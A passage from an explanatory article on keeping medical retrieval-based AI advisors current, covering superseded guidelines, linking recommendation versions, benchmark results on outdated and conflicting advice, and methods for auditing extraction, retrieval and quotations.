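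Keeping only the newest version of a guideline removes much more outdated advice. If the builder deletes the whole 2024 bladder cancer guideline when the 2025 one arrives, the advice about the withdrawn drug is deleted too. But it can be hard to tell what a new document replaces. A panel may issue a short update on a single drug and leave the rest of its guideline in force, and deleting the old document would then remove dozens of valid recommendations. The newest-only rule that Shen and colleagues used carries a similar risk.

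Deletion also makes it impossible to answer questions about the past. A doctor reviewing a decision from 2024 needs the advice that applied then.

### Living guidelines

The issuer of a living guideline watches continuously for new evidence and updates individual recommendations as soon as something changes. NICE makes updates in response to events such as a relevant new study, a policy change, a drug's withdrawal from the market or an important safety warning. McFarlane and colleagues found that NICE published updates to its COVID-19 guidelines an average of 29 days after deciding to make them.

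Such speed helps an advisor only if its copy of the guidelines is updated quickly too. Half of the drug recommendations in those guidelines changed or disappeared within 335 days, so a knowledge base refreshed once a year would have outdated text for about half of them just before each refresh. With monthly refreshes and a steady rate of change, the figure would be about 6%. Many of those changes were minor, but the software must fetch a change before it can assess its importance.

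A dose in a living guideline can change while the title and web address stay the same, so a program that looks only for new documents will miss the update. To catch it, the program has to compare the text of each recommendation with the stored copy.

The label "living" can be out of date. The American College of Physicians sometimes retires a topic from living status and announces this in its journal, according to Larkin and colleagues. A builder who misses the announcement would keep treating the advice as constantly reviewed. McFarlane and colleagues suggest that issuers save effort by keeping only selected recommendations living. One document would then contain advice on two different update schedules.

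### Weighting by date

Some systems, such as SCEPTER with its bonus for papers from the last five years, leave old documents in place and rank newer ones higher. Suppose a builder instead combines similarity and recency like this:

score = 0.7 × similarity + 0.3 × recency

Recency is scored from 0 for a 2018 document to 1 for a 2025 document, so a 2021 document gets 3 ÷ 7 = 0.43. Suppose a doctor asks about a treatment, and the search finds a new case report about one patient and a four-year-old guideline that is still valid. The similarity scores in this example are invented.

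| Document | Similarity | Recency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case report, 2025 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Guideline, 2021 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.73 |

The case report ranks first, although it matches the question less well and is much weaker evidence. Under this formula, each year of age lowers an excerpt's score as much as a 0.06 drop in similarity. Relevant and irrelevant excerpts often differ in similarity by little more than that, so a few years can decide the ranking.

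Lowering the recency weight below 0.22 would put the guideline first. But the search might also find two editions of another guideline. Say the 2024 edition has a similarity of 0.86, and its 2025 replacement, which is worded slightly differently, has 0.81. The replacement ranks first only if the weight is above 0.26, so no single weight ranks both pairs correctly.

SCEPTER's flat bonus handles the first pair correctly in 2025, because both documents are recent enough to receive it. For the same reason, it leaves the 2024 edition ahead of its replacement. Neither method solves the problem of the bladder cancer drug, because lowering the score of the 2024 recommendation does not help when no newer recommendation mentions the drug.

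A document's age is only a rough guide to whether its advice is still valid. A 2018 guideline that a panel reviewed and fully confirmed in 2025 is more dependable than a 2023 guideline that its issuer has abandoned. Builders who weight documents by date should use the date of the last confirmed review and apply the weighting only among documents of the same type. Two versions of the same guideline need no weighting, because the newer version replaces the older one on everything it covers.

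### Linking single recommendations

Links between versions avoid most of these errors if they connect recommendations and not whole documents. Each recommendation needs a status, such as current, changed, replaced or removed, and a pointer to its successor if it has one. The record for the bladder cancer drug might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Issuer and topic | EAU, muscle-invasive and metastatic bladder cancer |
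| Advice | Consider sacituzumab govitecan after earlier treatment |
| Strength | Weak |
| Last edition that included it | April 2024 |
| Status | Removed in March 2025 |
| Reason | Manufacturer withdrew FDA approval |
| Successor | None |

The system would exclude the old recommendation from ordinary searches but keep this short record available. A doctor who asked about the drug would learn that the panel had removed it and why. As with retracted papers, deleting the recommendation outright would leave the model to rely on its training, which could include the 2024 advice.

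Storing each recommendation as its own record also handles partial updates. When a panel revises the advice on one drug in a guideline of 62 recommendations, one record changes and the other 61 stay current. For a question about past care, the system can search the editions that were in force at the time.

Software can link each old recommendation to the closest new one by matching condition, treatment and patient group, which still works after a reorganization like the EAU's in 2026. A person should then read the pairs that differ, because a single changed word may alter the strength of the recommendation. For example, the 2025 edition upgraded the recommendation for nivolumab after bladder surgery, which had been rated weak the year before.

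Reviewing the changes may be manageable for a small collection. Zeng and colleagues found an average of 4.5 important changes per pair of versions. If a quarter of the cardiology index's 109 guidelines and consensus documents were updated each year, reviewers would have about 120 changes to check. The true number would be higher, because GPT-5 reported only clear changes and cardiology guidelines can be very long. Recommendations with no match in the new edition should be reviewed first, since the panel may have removed the advice or the software may have failed to find it.

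## How models answer when excerpts are old or disagree

Even a well-maintained knowledge base will sometimes return an outdated recommendation, or two recommendations that disagree. How the language model should respond depends on the kind of conflict.

| Conflict | Example | Right choice |
|---|---|---|
| The model's memory against an excerpt | The model learned a 2022 definition of obesity, and the excerpt gives the 2024 one | Whichever is current, which is sometimes the model's memory |
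| An old version against a new one | The search returns both definitions | The 2024 definition, unless the question is about earlier care |
| One issuer against another | One hospital allows exercise six weeks after a transplant, another after eight to twelve | Usually the advice of the hospital treating the patient |

### What models remember

Guan and colleagues tested models' memory with TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 multiple-choice questions based on their guideline lineages. Most questions describe a patient, and all name a guideline and its year. The options are that guideline's advice, the advice from an earlier edition, two plausible wrong answers and "I do not know".

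One question describes a 45-year-old Korean woman with signs of diabetes, a fatty liver, a waist of 87 cm and a body mass index (BMI, a measure of weight relative to height) of 24.2. Under the 2022 guideline of the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity, she is not obese because her BMI is below 25. The 2024 guideline adds waist size and related illness to the criteria, so the correct answer for that year is clinical obesity.

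The table shows how often four of the models chose each kind of answer without any documents.

| Model | Current advice | Outdated advice | Other wrong answers | "I do not know" or invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 15% | 3% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 17% | 3% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 8% | 2% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 25% | 14% | 6% |

GPT-5 chose the outdated advice five times as often as the other two wrong answers combined. If it had been guessing at random, it would have chosen those two more often than the outdated advice, so it had probably learned the old advice.

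Accuracy was lower for newer guidelines, and it declined gradually instead of dropping at the date when each model's training data ended. Guan and colleagues suggest this is because training text contains fewer mentions of recent guidance. A builder therefore can't assume that a model knows all the guidance published before that date.

The models did much worse on past advice. When the researchers changed the year in each question to that of the older edition, accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its previous level. They also asked whether particular statements matched the guideline in force in each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old advice to the new at the right point in fewer than 4% of cases. A model's memory is therefore unreliable for a doctor reviewing an old treatment decision.

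### Adding search tools

Guan and colleagues then gave two models access to search through ToolUniverse, a collection of biomedical search tools, and Biomni, a research agent that plans its own steps. In their summary, they report changes in accuracy from −3.15 to +14.14 percentage points, a range that combines questions about current advice with questions about past advice.

| Set-up | Current advice | Past advice |
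|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% (−1.2 points) | 30.9% (+3.6) |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% (+1.1) | 29.6% (+2.2) |
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% (+5.6) | 51.9% (+14.1) |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% (−3.2) | 43.6% (+5.9) |

Most clinical questions are about current advice, where the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 6. The 14-point gain, a relative improvement of 37%, applies only to questions about past advice, and GPT-5 still got almost half of those wrong.

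GPT-5 scored 79.7% without tools here but 71% in the earlier table. The lower figure includes versions of each question with the options rearranged or relabelled, which probably explains the difference. In the original versions, the current advice was always the first option, which may have made them easier.

Guan and colleagues describe one failure in detail, on a question about follow-up after treatment for a rare digestive tumour. The system found the right Spanish guideline, but a web search also returned several other documents, and the model answered incorrectly. They mainly blame the conflicting sources. However, the search log contains the guideline's abstract, which gives no follow-up schedule. If the system never opened the full text, the model lacked the recommendation it needed.

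### When the only guideline supplied is old

In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues at Google (2026) tested how seven Gemini models answer when given an outdated document and nothing newer. They compared the December 2025 and September 2026 editions of BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, and wrote 630 patient cases for which the newer edition had changed the advice.

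Without documents, an average of 70.9% of answers followed the new advice. Web search raised this by 4.6 percentage points, and supplying the new edition raised it by 15.0. Supplying the old edition lowered it well below 70.9% for every model.

An outdated guideline can therefore be worse than no guideline. Some of the models had been trained on the new advice or something close to it, but the old document led them away from it, so a builder can't rely on the model's memory to correct an outdated excerpt. But the models usually followed the document they received, which is what an advisor should do when that document is current.

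Even with the new edition, about 14% of answers did not follow its advice. The researchers had supplied the whole entry on each disease, which covers many kinds of patient. In a separate test on 3,200 cases, every model did better with only the relevant section than with the full entry, and the best result was 96.2%.

These figures come from one company's models, and Gemini also wrote the cases and graded the answers. Its grades matched physicians' ratings exactly in 89% of 200 cases, but those 200 did not include the cases about changed advice. Grading error is unlikely to explain the large drop with the old edition, because the same grading method detected the improvement with the new one.

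### Old and new advice together

A search can also return both versions of a recommendation. Zeng and colleagues used the 1,709 guideline changes described earlier to build a test called ChronoEvo. Each of 14 models received an old recommendation with its year, along with evidence from the newer guideline and its year. The prompt asked for an updated recommendation. GPT-5 then judged each answer on three questions:

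- Does it reflect the main direction of the change?
- Is it consistent with the current advice?
- Does it include every clinically important part of the change?

Zeng and colleagues call the first of these recognition and the third full incorporation.

| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
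| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the strongest model in the test. Out of 1,000 changes, it would recognise 980, fully incorporate 779, and give clinically incorrect advice for 84. Larger models usually did better on all three measures, but the gap between recognition and full incorporation hardly narrowed with size within a model family. MedGemma's medical training did not close the gap either.

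A change in rectal cancer treatment, an example from Guan and colleagues, illustrates partial updating. In 2021, a Spanish guideline reserved "watch and wait" (close monitoring instead of surgery) for trials and individually selected patients. The 2025 edition advises doctors to present it as an option when the initial treatment has produced a well-documented complete response, with no sign of the tumour remaining. The answers below are invented.

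| Answer | Error |
|---|---|
| "Present watch and wait as an option in localized rectal cancer." | It omits the complete response, so a patient who still has a tumour might not get surgery |
| "After a complete response, reserve watch and wait for individually selected patients." | It keeps the old restriction |
| "After a complete response, watch and wait is preferred to surgery." | It turns an option into a preference |

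A clinician who knows only that the guideline has become more favourable to watch and wait might accept any of these answers. Each could also include a correct reference to the 2025 edition.

Zeng and colleagues studied the errors of one small model, Qwen3-4B, more closely. When a panel had replaced a piece of advice, the model recognised 94.5% of the changes but fully incorporated only 41.1%. When a panel had removed advice, the model fully incorporated 72.0% of the changes. These figures come from just 73 replacements and 75 removals, and the overall variation between the 12 kinds of change could be due to chance. Nobody has reported the same breakdown for the stronger models.

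Qwen3-4B gave outdated advice in only 5.9% of its answers, but 41.5% were incomplete. Most of the incomplete answers therefore had other faults, such as a missing condition, the wrong recommendation strength or the wrong group of patients. The model was most likely to give outdated advice when a panel had changed a recommendation's strength (10.7%) or extended it to more patients (10.6%). It did so in 3.0% of answers about new recommendations.

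The researchers also tried a prompt that told the model to give the newer evidence priority.

| Qwen3-4B's answers | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that favours new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kept outdated advice | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| Mixed old and new advice | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| Clinically correct | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Fully incorporated the change | 58.5% | 59.3% |

The first three improvements are statistically significant, but the last could be due to chance. Such a prompt is worth using because it takes almost no effort, but it mainly removes old advice and does little to restore missing conditions.

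Two surgeons checked 300 of the answers and judged that 144 did not fully incorporate the change. They considered 61 of those clinically incorrect and the other 83 incomplete but consistent with current advice. The researchers had added 50 cases of selected kinds of change to the sample, so these proportions don't apply to the whole test. GPT-5 had rated slightly more of the same answers complete than the surgeons did.

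The test itself may have caused some of the omissions. The prompt asked for a concise recommendation, and the models received selected evidence, not the whole guideline. If that evidence lacked a condition, a model could supply it only from its training.

ChronoEvo does not test models on the new evidence without the old recommendation, so it can't show whether removing superseded excerpts would make answers more complete. Removing them would at least prevent a model from copying old advice from an excerpt. Displaying the current recommendation word for word would also keep any conditions attached to it that a paraphrase might omit.

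### Contradictory research papers

In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) studied conflicts between PubMed abstracts published from 1975 to 2025. They took their questions from Australian patient leaflets covering 1,476 medicines. A typical question is "How do I use abacavir?" (an HIV drug). They used the leaflet's text as the correct answer.

Each model received five abstracts per question, chosen in one of three ways. The "most similar" set contained the abstracts that ranked highest for the question. For the other two sets, software compared similar sentences in the available abstracts and estimated how likely they were to contradict each other. One set contained the abstracts with the highest average scores, and the other contained those with the lowest. The table gives the word overlap between the models' answers and the leaflets, on a scale from 0 to 1.

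| Model | Most similar | Most contradictory | Least contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.151 |
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 0.066 | 0.060 | 0.064 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.114 | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| Med-LLaMA3-8B | 0.156 | 0.134 | 0.137 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.163 | 0.131 | 0.140 |
| Average | 0.131 | 0.114 | 0.118 |

Javadi and colleagues state that contradictory abstracts lowered the overlap by an average of 18.2%, but the average in their own results is about 12%, with a range from 4% for Falcon to 20% for Mixtral. They also report an average fall of 8.3% in a measure of similarity in meaning, but that is the figure for Mixtral alone, and the average in their results is about 5%.

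Contradiction explains only part of even the smaller fall, because the least contradictory abstracts also lowered the overlap, by about 9%. Neither this set nor the more contradictory one was chosen for relevance to the question, so much of the fall may come from less relevant text. In the fairest comparison, between these two sets, the more contradictory one scored about 3.5% lower.

The ranking for the "most similar" set gave extra points to newer abstracts, although Javadi and colleagues describe this as a way to favour a range of dates. That set could therefore have done better because its abstracts were newer as well as more relevant.

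Word overlap is also a weak test of correctness, as in the study of figure captions described earlier. A correct answer in technical language could score poorly against a leaflet written for patients. The study is therefore weak evidence about how much contradictions harm medical answers, and we can infer little about current models from the small ones it tested.

### Disagreement between issuers

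Two current guidelines can disagree without either being out of date. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) cites an analysis that sorted recommendations from guidelines on preventing cardiovascular disease into 124 groups. Only 44 (35%) included consistent recommendations. Panels may weigh the same evidence differently, or work in countries with different drugs and budgets.

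Bergamaschi and colleagues compared the US and international editions of BMJ Best Practice on 82 topics and wrote 731 pairs of cases where the advice differed. The prompt named the patient's region. When given no documents, the Gemini models scored an average of 11.1 percentage points higher on the US cases than on the international ones. Web search raised the international scores by 4.2 points and left the US scores almost unchanged.

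Supplying the right edition raised the international scores by 18.9 points, to 77.0%, and reduced the gap with the US scores to 5.4 points. Supplying the other region's edition sharply lowered both sets of scores. Some answers used British terms, such as 999 for the emergency number, but applied US criteria for diagnosis or treatment. A British doctor could easily mistake such an answer for local advice.

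Advice can differ within a country too. For *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026) collected 102 patient handbooks from 23 US transplant centers and 1,115 questions from sources such as patient forums. One patient asked how soon they could travel abroad again after a heart transplant. The answer could be three, six or twelve months, depending on the handbook.

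The researchers had a model, Qwen3-32B, answer each question using each relevant handbook separately, then compare the answers in pairs. A second paper by the same team, *Auditing Institutional Heterogeneity for Generative AI in Patient Education* (2026), corrects the number of comparisons from 5.7 million to 1,772,261, because the first count included some pairs more than once. In 91% of the pairs, at least one handbook had no answer. The table covers the 156,876 pairs in which both handbooks had one.

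| Relationship | Share of pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible, with different details | 57.3% | One handbook lists side effects, and the other also explains how to manage them |
| Consistent | 22.9% | Both advise against grapefruit because it interacts with the drug tacrolimus |
| Substantially different | 19.8% | One allows exercise after 6 weeks, the other after 8 to 12 |
| Directly contradictory | 0.06% | One allows live donors with an incompatible blood type, the other does not |

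A search for direct contradictions between handbooks would have found only 87 pairs and missed about 31,000 substantial differences. For some questions, substantial differences were the most common result. For example, both handbooks had an answer on dental care after a heart transplant in 97 pairs, and 52 of those pairs differed substantially.

Excerpts can give different advice without conflicting. One kidney handbook advises weekly blood tests for the first month, while a lung handbook advises tests twice a week for twelve weeks. Kidney and lung patients may need different schedules. If an advisor removed the organ names from the excerpts, these two correct schedules would look contradictory.

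The 19.8% is also uncertain. Two people labelled 200 pairs and agreed on 73% of them. When they agreed, the model chose the same label 88% of the time, but it often confused differences in detail with substantial differences. When the researchers gave the same model a simpler prompt, it repeated the label for only four of 40 pairs it had originally labelled substantially different. Some differences may also come from retrieval errors, where the system found the right passage in one handbook but missed it in another.

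### Choosing one answer

An advisor should choose a single recommendation when it has a clear reason to prefer one. If the same issuer has replaced its old advice, ordinary software can remove the old version before the model receives it. The software needs a confirmed link between the two versions, as described earlier, because weighting by date is unreliable.

The advisor can also choose between conflicting excerpts when it knows where the patient is receiving care. The transplant team suggests limiting the search to guidance from the treating center. Similarly, a hospital in Manchester could set its advisor to use NICE guidance first. The answer should still say who issued the guidance, because a clinician may be caring for a patient from elsewhere.

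Memory is harder to use because the model cannot cite a source for what it learned in training. A model may miss a new guideline if it relies on its memory, or repeat old advice if it always follows the excerpt. GPT-5 chose outdated advice in 15% of the TempoMed-Bench questions, so its memory is not reliable enough to overrule a current guideline. Still, if the model's answer without documents differs from the excerpt, the system could treat that as a warning and check for a newer edition before it replies.

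### Showing both answers

When two current sources disagree and nothing about the patient or hospital determines which to follow, the advisor should present both recommendations, with the issuer, date, strength and patient group for each. It should not combine them. For example, if two centers' handbooks give different waiting times before exercise, advice to wait "about eight weeks" would be a compromise that neither center had approved.

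A new trial that contradicts a guideline also belongs in the answer, with a note that the panel has not yet considered it. The clinician can then judge whether the trial is strong enough to justify departing from the guideline.

*ARCagent* (2026) describes a system for handling disagreements between guidelines on ME/CFS, also called chronic fatigue syndrome. Its builders keep a register of which sources disagree and on which claims. They attach this information to the excerpts, so that when a search returns one, software can detect the conflict without relying on the model to notice it. The model then writes an answer that attributes each position to its source. Such a register covers only conflicts that someone has recorded, and it needs updating whenever a guideline changes.

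Showing every small difference would make answers too long to be useful. In the transplant study, over half of the pairs differed only in compatible details, which a single answer could combine while citing each source. Presenting sources separately is most useful when the difference would change what the clinician does.

### Declining to answer

An advisor should decline to recommend a treatment when it finds only superseded advice, or when the excerpts don't cover the patient. It can still explain that a panel has withdrawn the advice, as with the bladder cancer drug described earlier. If the right advice depends on a missing fact, such as kidney function or the treating hospital, the advisor should ask for it.

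Models that decline more questions can give fewer correct answers as well as fewer wrong ones, as the TempoMed-Bench results for two older models show. Per 1,000 questions, GPT-5 gave about 707 correct and 179 wrong answers, while GPT-4o, which answered "I do not know" more often, gave about 450 correct and 93 wrong. The models also differ in knowledge, so declining more often does not explain the whole difference. Whether avoiding wrong answers is worth losing correct ones depends on the question, since a wrong dose can do far more harm than a delay while the clinician looks up the right one.

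A system may also decline to answer because its search failed. In the transplant study, in 73.6% of cases, the model replied that the handbook did not address the question. An earlier version of the system, with weaker retrieval and a smaller model, gave that reply an average of 13.6 percentage points more often, so it probably missed some information that was in the handbooks. "I found no current recommendation in these sources" is more accurate than "no recommendation exists", and a list of the guidelines searched would help the clinician decide where to look next.

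## Checks and audits

To correct a wrong answer, an advisor's builder has to know which stage caused it. The builder can find out by following one document from its publisher to the answer. This matters because a fix to one stage may not correct an error in another. For example, a better language model does not help if the stored dose is wrong, nor does retrieving more excerpts if the search never found the guideline.

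### Tracing a wrong answer

Suppose a doctor asks for the dravolin dose for a patient with gout and an eGFR of 25, and the advisor replies "40 mg twice daily". In this version of the invented example, the guideline has a table that gives the dose as 40 mg twice daily for an eGFR of 30 or more and 10 mg once daily for 15 to 29. Below 15, the drug should be avoided. The right answer is 10 mg once daily.

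| Question | How to check | Result in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Could the search find the guideline? | Look on the issuer's site and in each database | Yes, on the issuer's site but not in PubMed |
| Did the builder collect it? | Look for the current edition in the list of downloads | Yes |
| Did the quality filter keep it? | Look it up in the filter's log | Yes |
| Did extraction leave it intact? | Compare the stored text with the page | No, the doses have lost their eGFR headings |
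| Is the excerpt in the index? | Look it up by its identifier | Yes |
| Did the system retrieve it? | Repeat the question and note the excerpt's rank | No, it ranks 14th and the system returns five |
| Can the model use it? | Put a correct copy into the prompt by hand | Yes, the model answers "10 mg once daily" |

The excerpt ranked low because extraction had removed "eGFR", one of the main terms in the question. A builder who looked only at the search results would blame retrieval and might increase the number of excerpts returned from five to 15. The model would then receive three instructions in a row, "40 mg twice daily 10 mg once daily avoid", with nothing to show which one applied. Once the builder restores the table's headings and reindexes it, the excerpt ranks second and the advisor gives the right dose.

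More than one stage can fail, so the builder should run all seven checks even after finding a fault. Giving the model a correct excerpt by hand tests it separately from the earlier stages. If the model had still answered "40 mg twice daily", repairing the table would not have been enough.

This procedure starts from the document that should have supplied the answer, so it works for missing and outdated advice. When a wrong statement has a reference, it is quicker to trace the answer back to the excerpt and then to the page. If the excerpt differs from the page, extraction failed. If the excerpt matches the page but the answer does not, the model introduced the error. If all three agree, the source may be wrong, retracted or superseded.

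Researchers rarely test the stages separately. In *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Zhao, Miao and colleagues reviewed 157 studies of retrieval systems in health care published up to May 2026.

| What the researchers tested | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Retrieval by itself | 47 (30%) |
| Whether answers were faithful to the retrieved text | 41 (26%) |
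| Small units of an answer, such as single claims, against the evidence | 22 (14%) |
| Safety, by a formal method | 45 (29%) |
| Performance in clinical work or close to it | 17 (11%) |

For most systems, the review counted only tests of retrieval and later steps. The exception was systems that store knowledge as a network of linked concepts, but only six of the 27 studies of these systems tested how well the network was built. The published evaluations therefore provide little evidence about errors in searching, filtering and extraction.

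### How many excerpts to check

Fault tracing begins with a known error. A builder can look for unknown errors by comparing a random sample of excerpts with the original pages.

If a share *p* of all excerpts is wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* excerpts contains no errors is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1% of excerpts contain errors, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or about 5%. A builder who finds no errors in 300 excerpts can therefore be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. In a knowledge base of 50,000 excerpts, up to about 500 could contain errors. When a sample of *n* excerpts has no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is approximately 3 ÷ *n*.

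| Excerpts checked, with no errors found | Highest plausible error rate | Possible bad excerpts among 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,500 |
| 300 | 1% | 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 |

A single error in the sample of 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, or nearly 800 excerpts.

These figures hold only if the checker notices every error. If the checker notices only 80% of them, the limit after a clean sample of 300 is 3 ÷ (300 × 0.8) = 1.25%, or 625 excerpts.

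They also assume that errors are independent, but excerpts from one file often share a fault. Suppose the sample has ten excerpts from each of 30 documents. The correlation between errors in the same document is 0 if they are scattered at random, and 1 if each document is either all right or all wrong. If it is 0.2, the sample is worth only

300 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 107

independent excerpts, and the limit rises to about 2.8%. Taking one excerpt from each of 300 documents avoids this problem.

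Checking a sample of stored excerpts cannot reveal passages that extraction dropped. To find those, the builder also needs to sample the original documents and look for each sampled recommendation in the knowledge base.

### Doses, thresholds and contraindications

A contraindication is a reason not to give a treatment. For example, taking ciclosporin is a contraindication to dravolin. An error in a dose, threshold or contraindication can injure a patient, while an error in a background paragraph seldom changes the treatment. Doses and thresholds are also especially prone to extraction errors.

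A simple random sample includes few of the excerpts that contain a dose, threshold or contraindication. If 2,000 of 50,000 excerpts contain one, a sample of 300 would include about 12 of them. Finding no errors in those 12 would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to 22%, or 440 of the 2,000.

Drawing another 300 excerpts from this group alone would lower the limit to about 1%, or 20 excerpts. The builder could also read all 2,000 excerpts in the group. At two minutes each, this would take 67 hours, a modest amount of time for the part of the knowledge base that can do the most harm.

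Software can select these passages by looking for units such as "mg" and phrases such as "do not use". It should search the original documents as well as the excerpts, because an excerpt that has lost its warning no longer contains the phrase that would flag it.

### Test questions and version records

Every update can break something that used to work, so builders need a fixed set of questions to rerun after each one. Each question should come with the passage the system should retrieve, the points a correct answer must include, and any advice that would be dangerous. Some questions should have no answer in the knowledge base, to test whether the advisor declines to answer. The set should also include questions the advisor got wrong in the past, including the one about dravolin.

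The total score can hide a serious new error. Suppose the advisor answers 180 of 200 questions correctly before an update and 182 afterwards. The update may have fixed eight answers and broken six others. If one of those six now omits a contraindication, the builder should not release the update, despite the higher score.

Results also vary between runs, because either the answers or the checks can change. In the study of cardiology guidelines described earlier, Masimov and colleagues found that a single run caught 36% to 41% of the confirmed errors, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. If an advisor gives a dangerous answer a fifth of the time, a single test has an 80% chance of missing it, and five tests still have a 33% chance of missing it all five times (0.8⁵).

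The expected answers to the test questions need updating whenever a guideline changes. A builder who repeatedly adjusts the system to pass the same questions should also keep a second set in reserve, because the score on the first set will rise faster than the system improves.

A version record should list the date of the knowledge base, the extraction software, the embedding model, the search settings, the prompt and the language model, so that the builder can tell what changed when a score falls. Suppose a builder replaces the language model and adds 5,000 documents in the same week, and the score drops from 180 to 168. If the new model scores 181 with the old documents and the old model scores 169 with the new ones, the documents are the likely cause. The builder can run this comparison only if they kept copies of the old model and the old documents.

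### Records that link each claim to its excerpt

A source record saves the evidence behind one claim at the time of the answer. For the repaired dravolin answer, it might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Give dravolin 10 mg once daily |
| Supporting text | Dravolin for acute gout, eGFR 15 to 29: 10 mg once daily |
| Source | Guideline title, 2025 edition, page 14 |
| Excerpt | Identifier, version and rank in the search |
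| Other excerpts retrieved | Identifiers and ranks |
| Software | Versions of the knowledge base, prompt and language model |
| Time of answer | Date and time |

The record should include excerpts that the model received but did not cite. Without them, an investigator could not tell whether the search missed a warning or the model received it but did not use it.

In *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, Alu and Oluwadare (2026) propose a system that would store the version and evidence grade of each source, log every query and every change to the knowledge base, and have a second program check that the cited text supports the answer. An investigator could later replay the log to see what information the advisor had.

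To prevent tampering, the system would calculate a hash of each log entry. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the entry. A database shared by approved institutions would store the hashes, and the patient data would stay in the hospital.

Alu and Oluwadare describe their paper as purely conceptual, and they did not build or test any of this. Its "clinical simulation" is a written example about a patient with suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The imagined system retrieves a guideline and recommends 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight, labelled "Strong recommendation, Low quality of evidence". The example shows a useful way to display an answer, but it is not evidence that a real system would choose the right passage or that clinicians would check it. Alu and Oluwadare plan to test accuracy on existing question sets and then recruit 50 to 60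 clinicians.

The design's sample log entry has no field for the language model's version, which a faithful replay would need. The entry stores patient data only as hashes, so an investigator would have to obtain the original data from the hospital. A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the record since the system made it, but the record may still contain a wrong dose.

### Checking quotations

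Alu and Oluwadare write that their design would give every statement a known source "by construction". In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how close current models come to that. They asked 14 models to answer 222 questions about heart disease prevention and diabetes, and to support each claim with an exact quotation from one of four US guidelines. A model wrote the questions from the guidelines.

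All 14 models received the same sections of the guidelines, so differences in their results came from how they wrote the answers, not from retrieval. Ordinary software checked whether each quotation appeared in the cited section, allowing for small formatting differences and omissions marked with an ellipsis. A language model that could not see the rest of the guideline then judged whether the quotations supported the claim. The table gives each result as a share of all the claims the model made.

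| Model | Had a quotation | Quotation matched the source | Quotation fully supported the claim | Full support after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
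| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

Most models copied text accurately but quoted too little of it. Nearly all of Claude Opus 5's quotations supported at least part of the claim, yet only 37.1% of its claims had full support. When the researchers searched the same sections for better quotations, the figure rose to 85.1%, so the text given to the model had usually contained the evidence.

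The dravolin answer shows why partial support matters. If the claim is "Give 10 mg once daily when eGFR is 15 to 29" and the quotation is "10 mg once daily", the quotation matches the guideline exactly, but the doctor cannot tell from it whether the dose applies to this patient. Showing the whole recommendation, as suggested earlier, would often solve this.

Software can easily check every answer for matching text, and builders should run this check. Like a check of references, however, it does not catch outdated or missing advice. Zhang and colleagues measured how easily a reader could verify the answers, not whether the advice was right for the patient.

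### Checking claims against guidelines

Masimov and colleagues built a cardiology system that checks claims instead of quotations. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions, and GPT-4.1 mini, the weakest model in the quotation test, compared each claim in the answers with the guidelines. The system rewrote any claim that GPT-4.1 mini judged wrong and checked it again.

The researchers then read all 606 claims that the checker flagged on its first pass, and a physician confirmed the ones that seemed to be real errors.

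| What the flagged claim turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| A real error | 284 (47%) |
| A mistake by the checker | 235 (39%) |
| Advice that followed another source | 50 (8%) |
| A mismatch between guideline versions | 37 (6%) |

The counts include repeats because the system ran three times with four search set-ups. Fewer than half of the flags were real errors, so trusting the checker would have roughly doubled the error count.

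Some of the corrections also introduced new errors. The final answers still contained 76 flagged claims, 27 of which were correct. Rewriting had introduced 17 (35%) of the 49 real errors that remained. In 85% to 95% of cases, the checker eventually flagged no more problems, but the answer was not always right.

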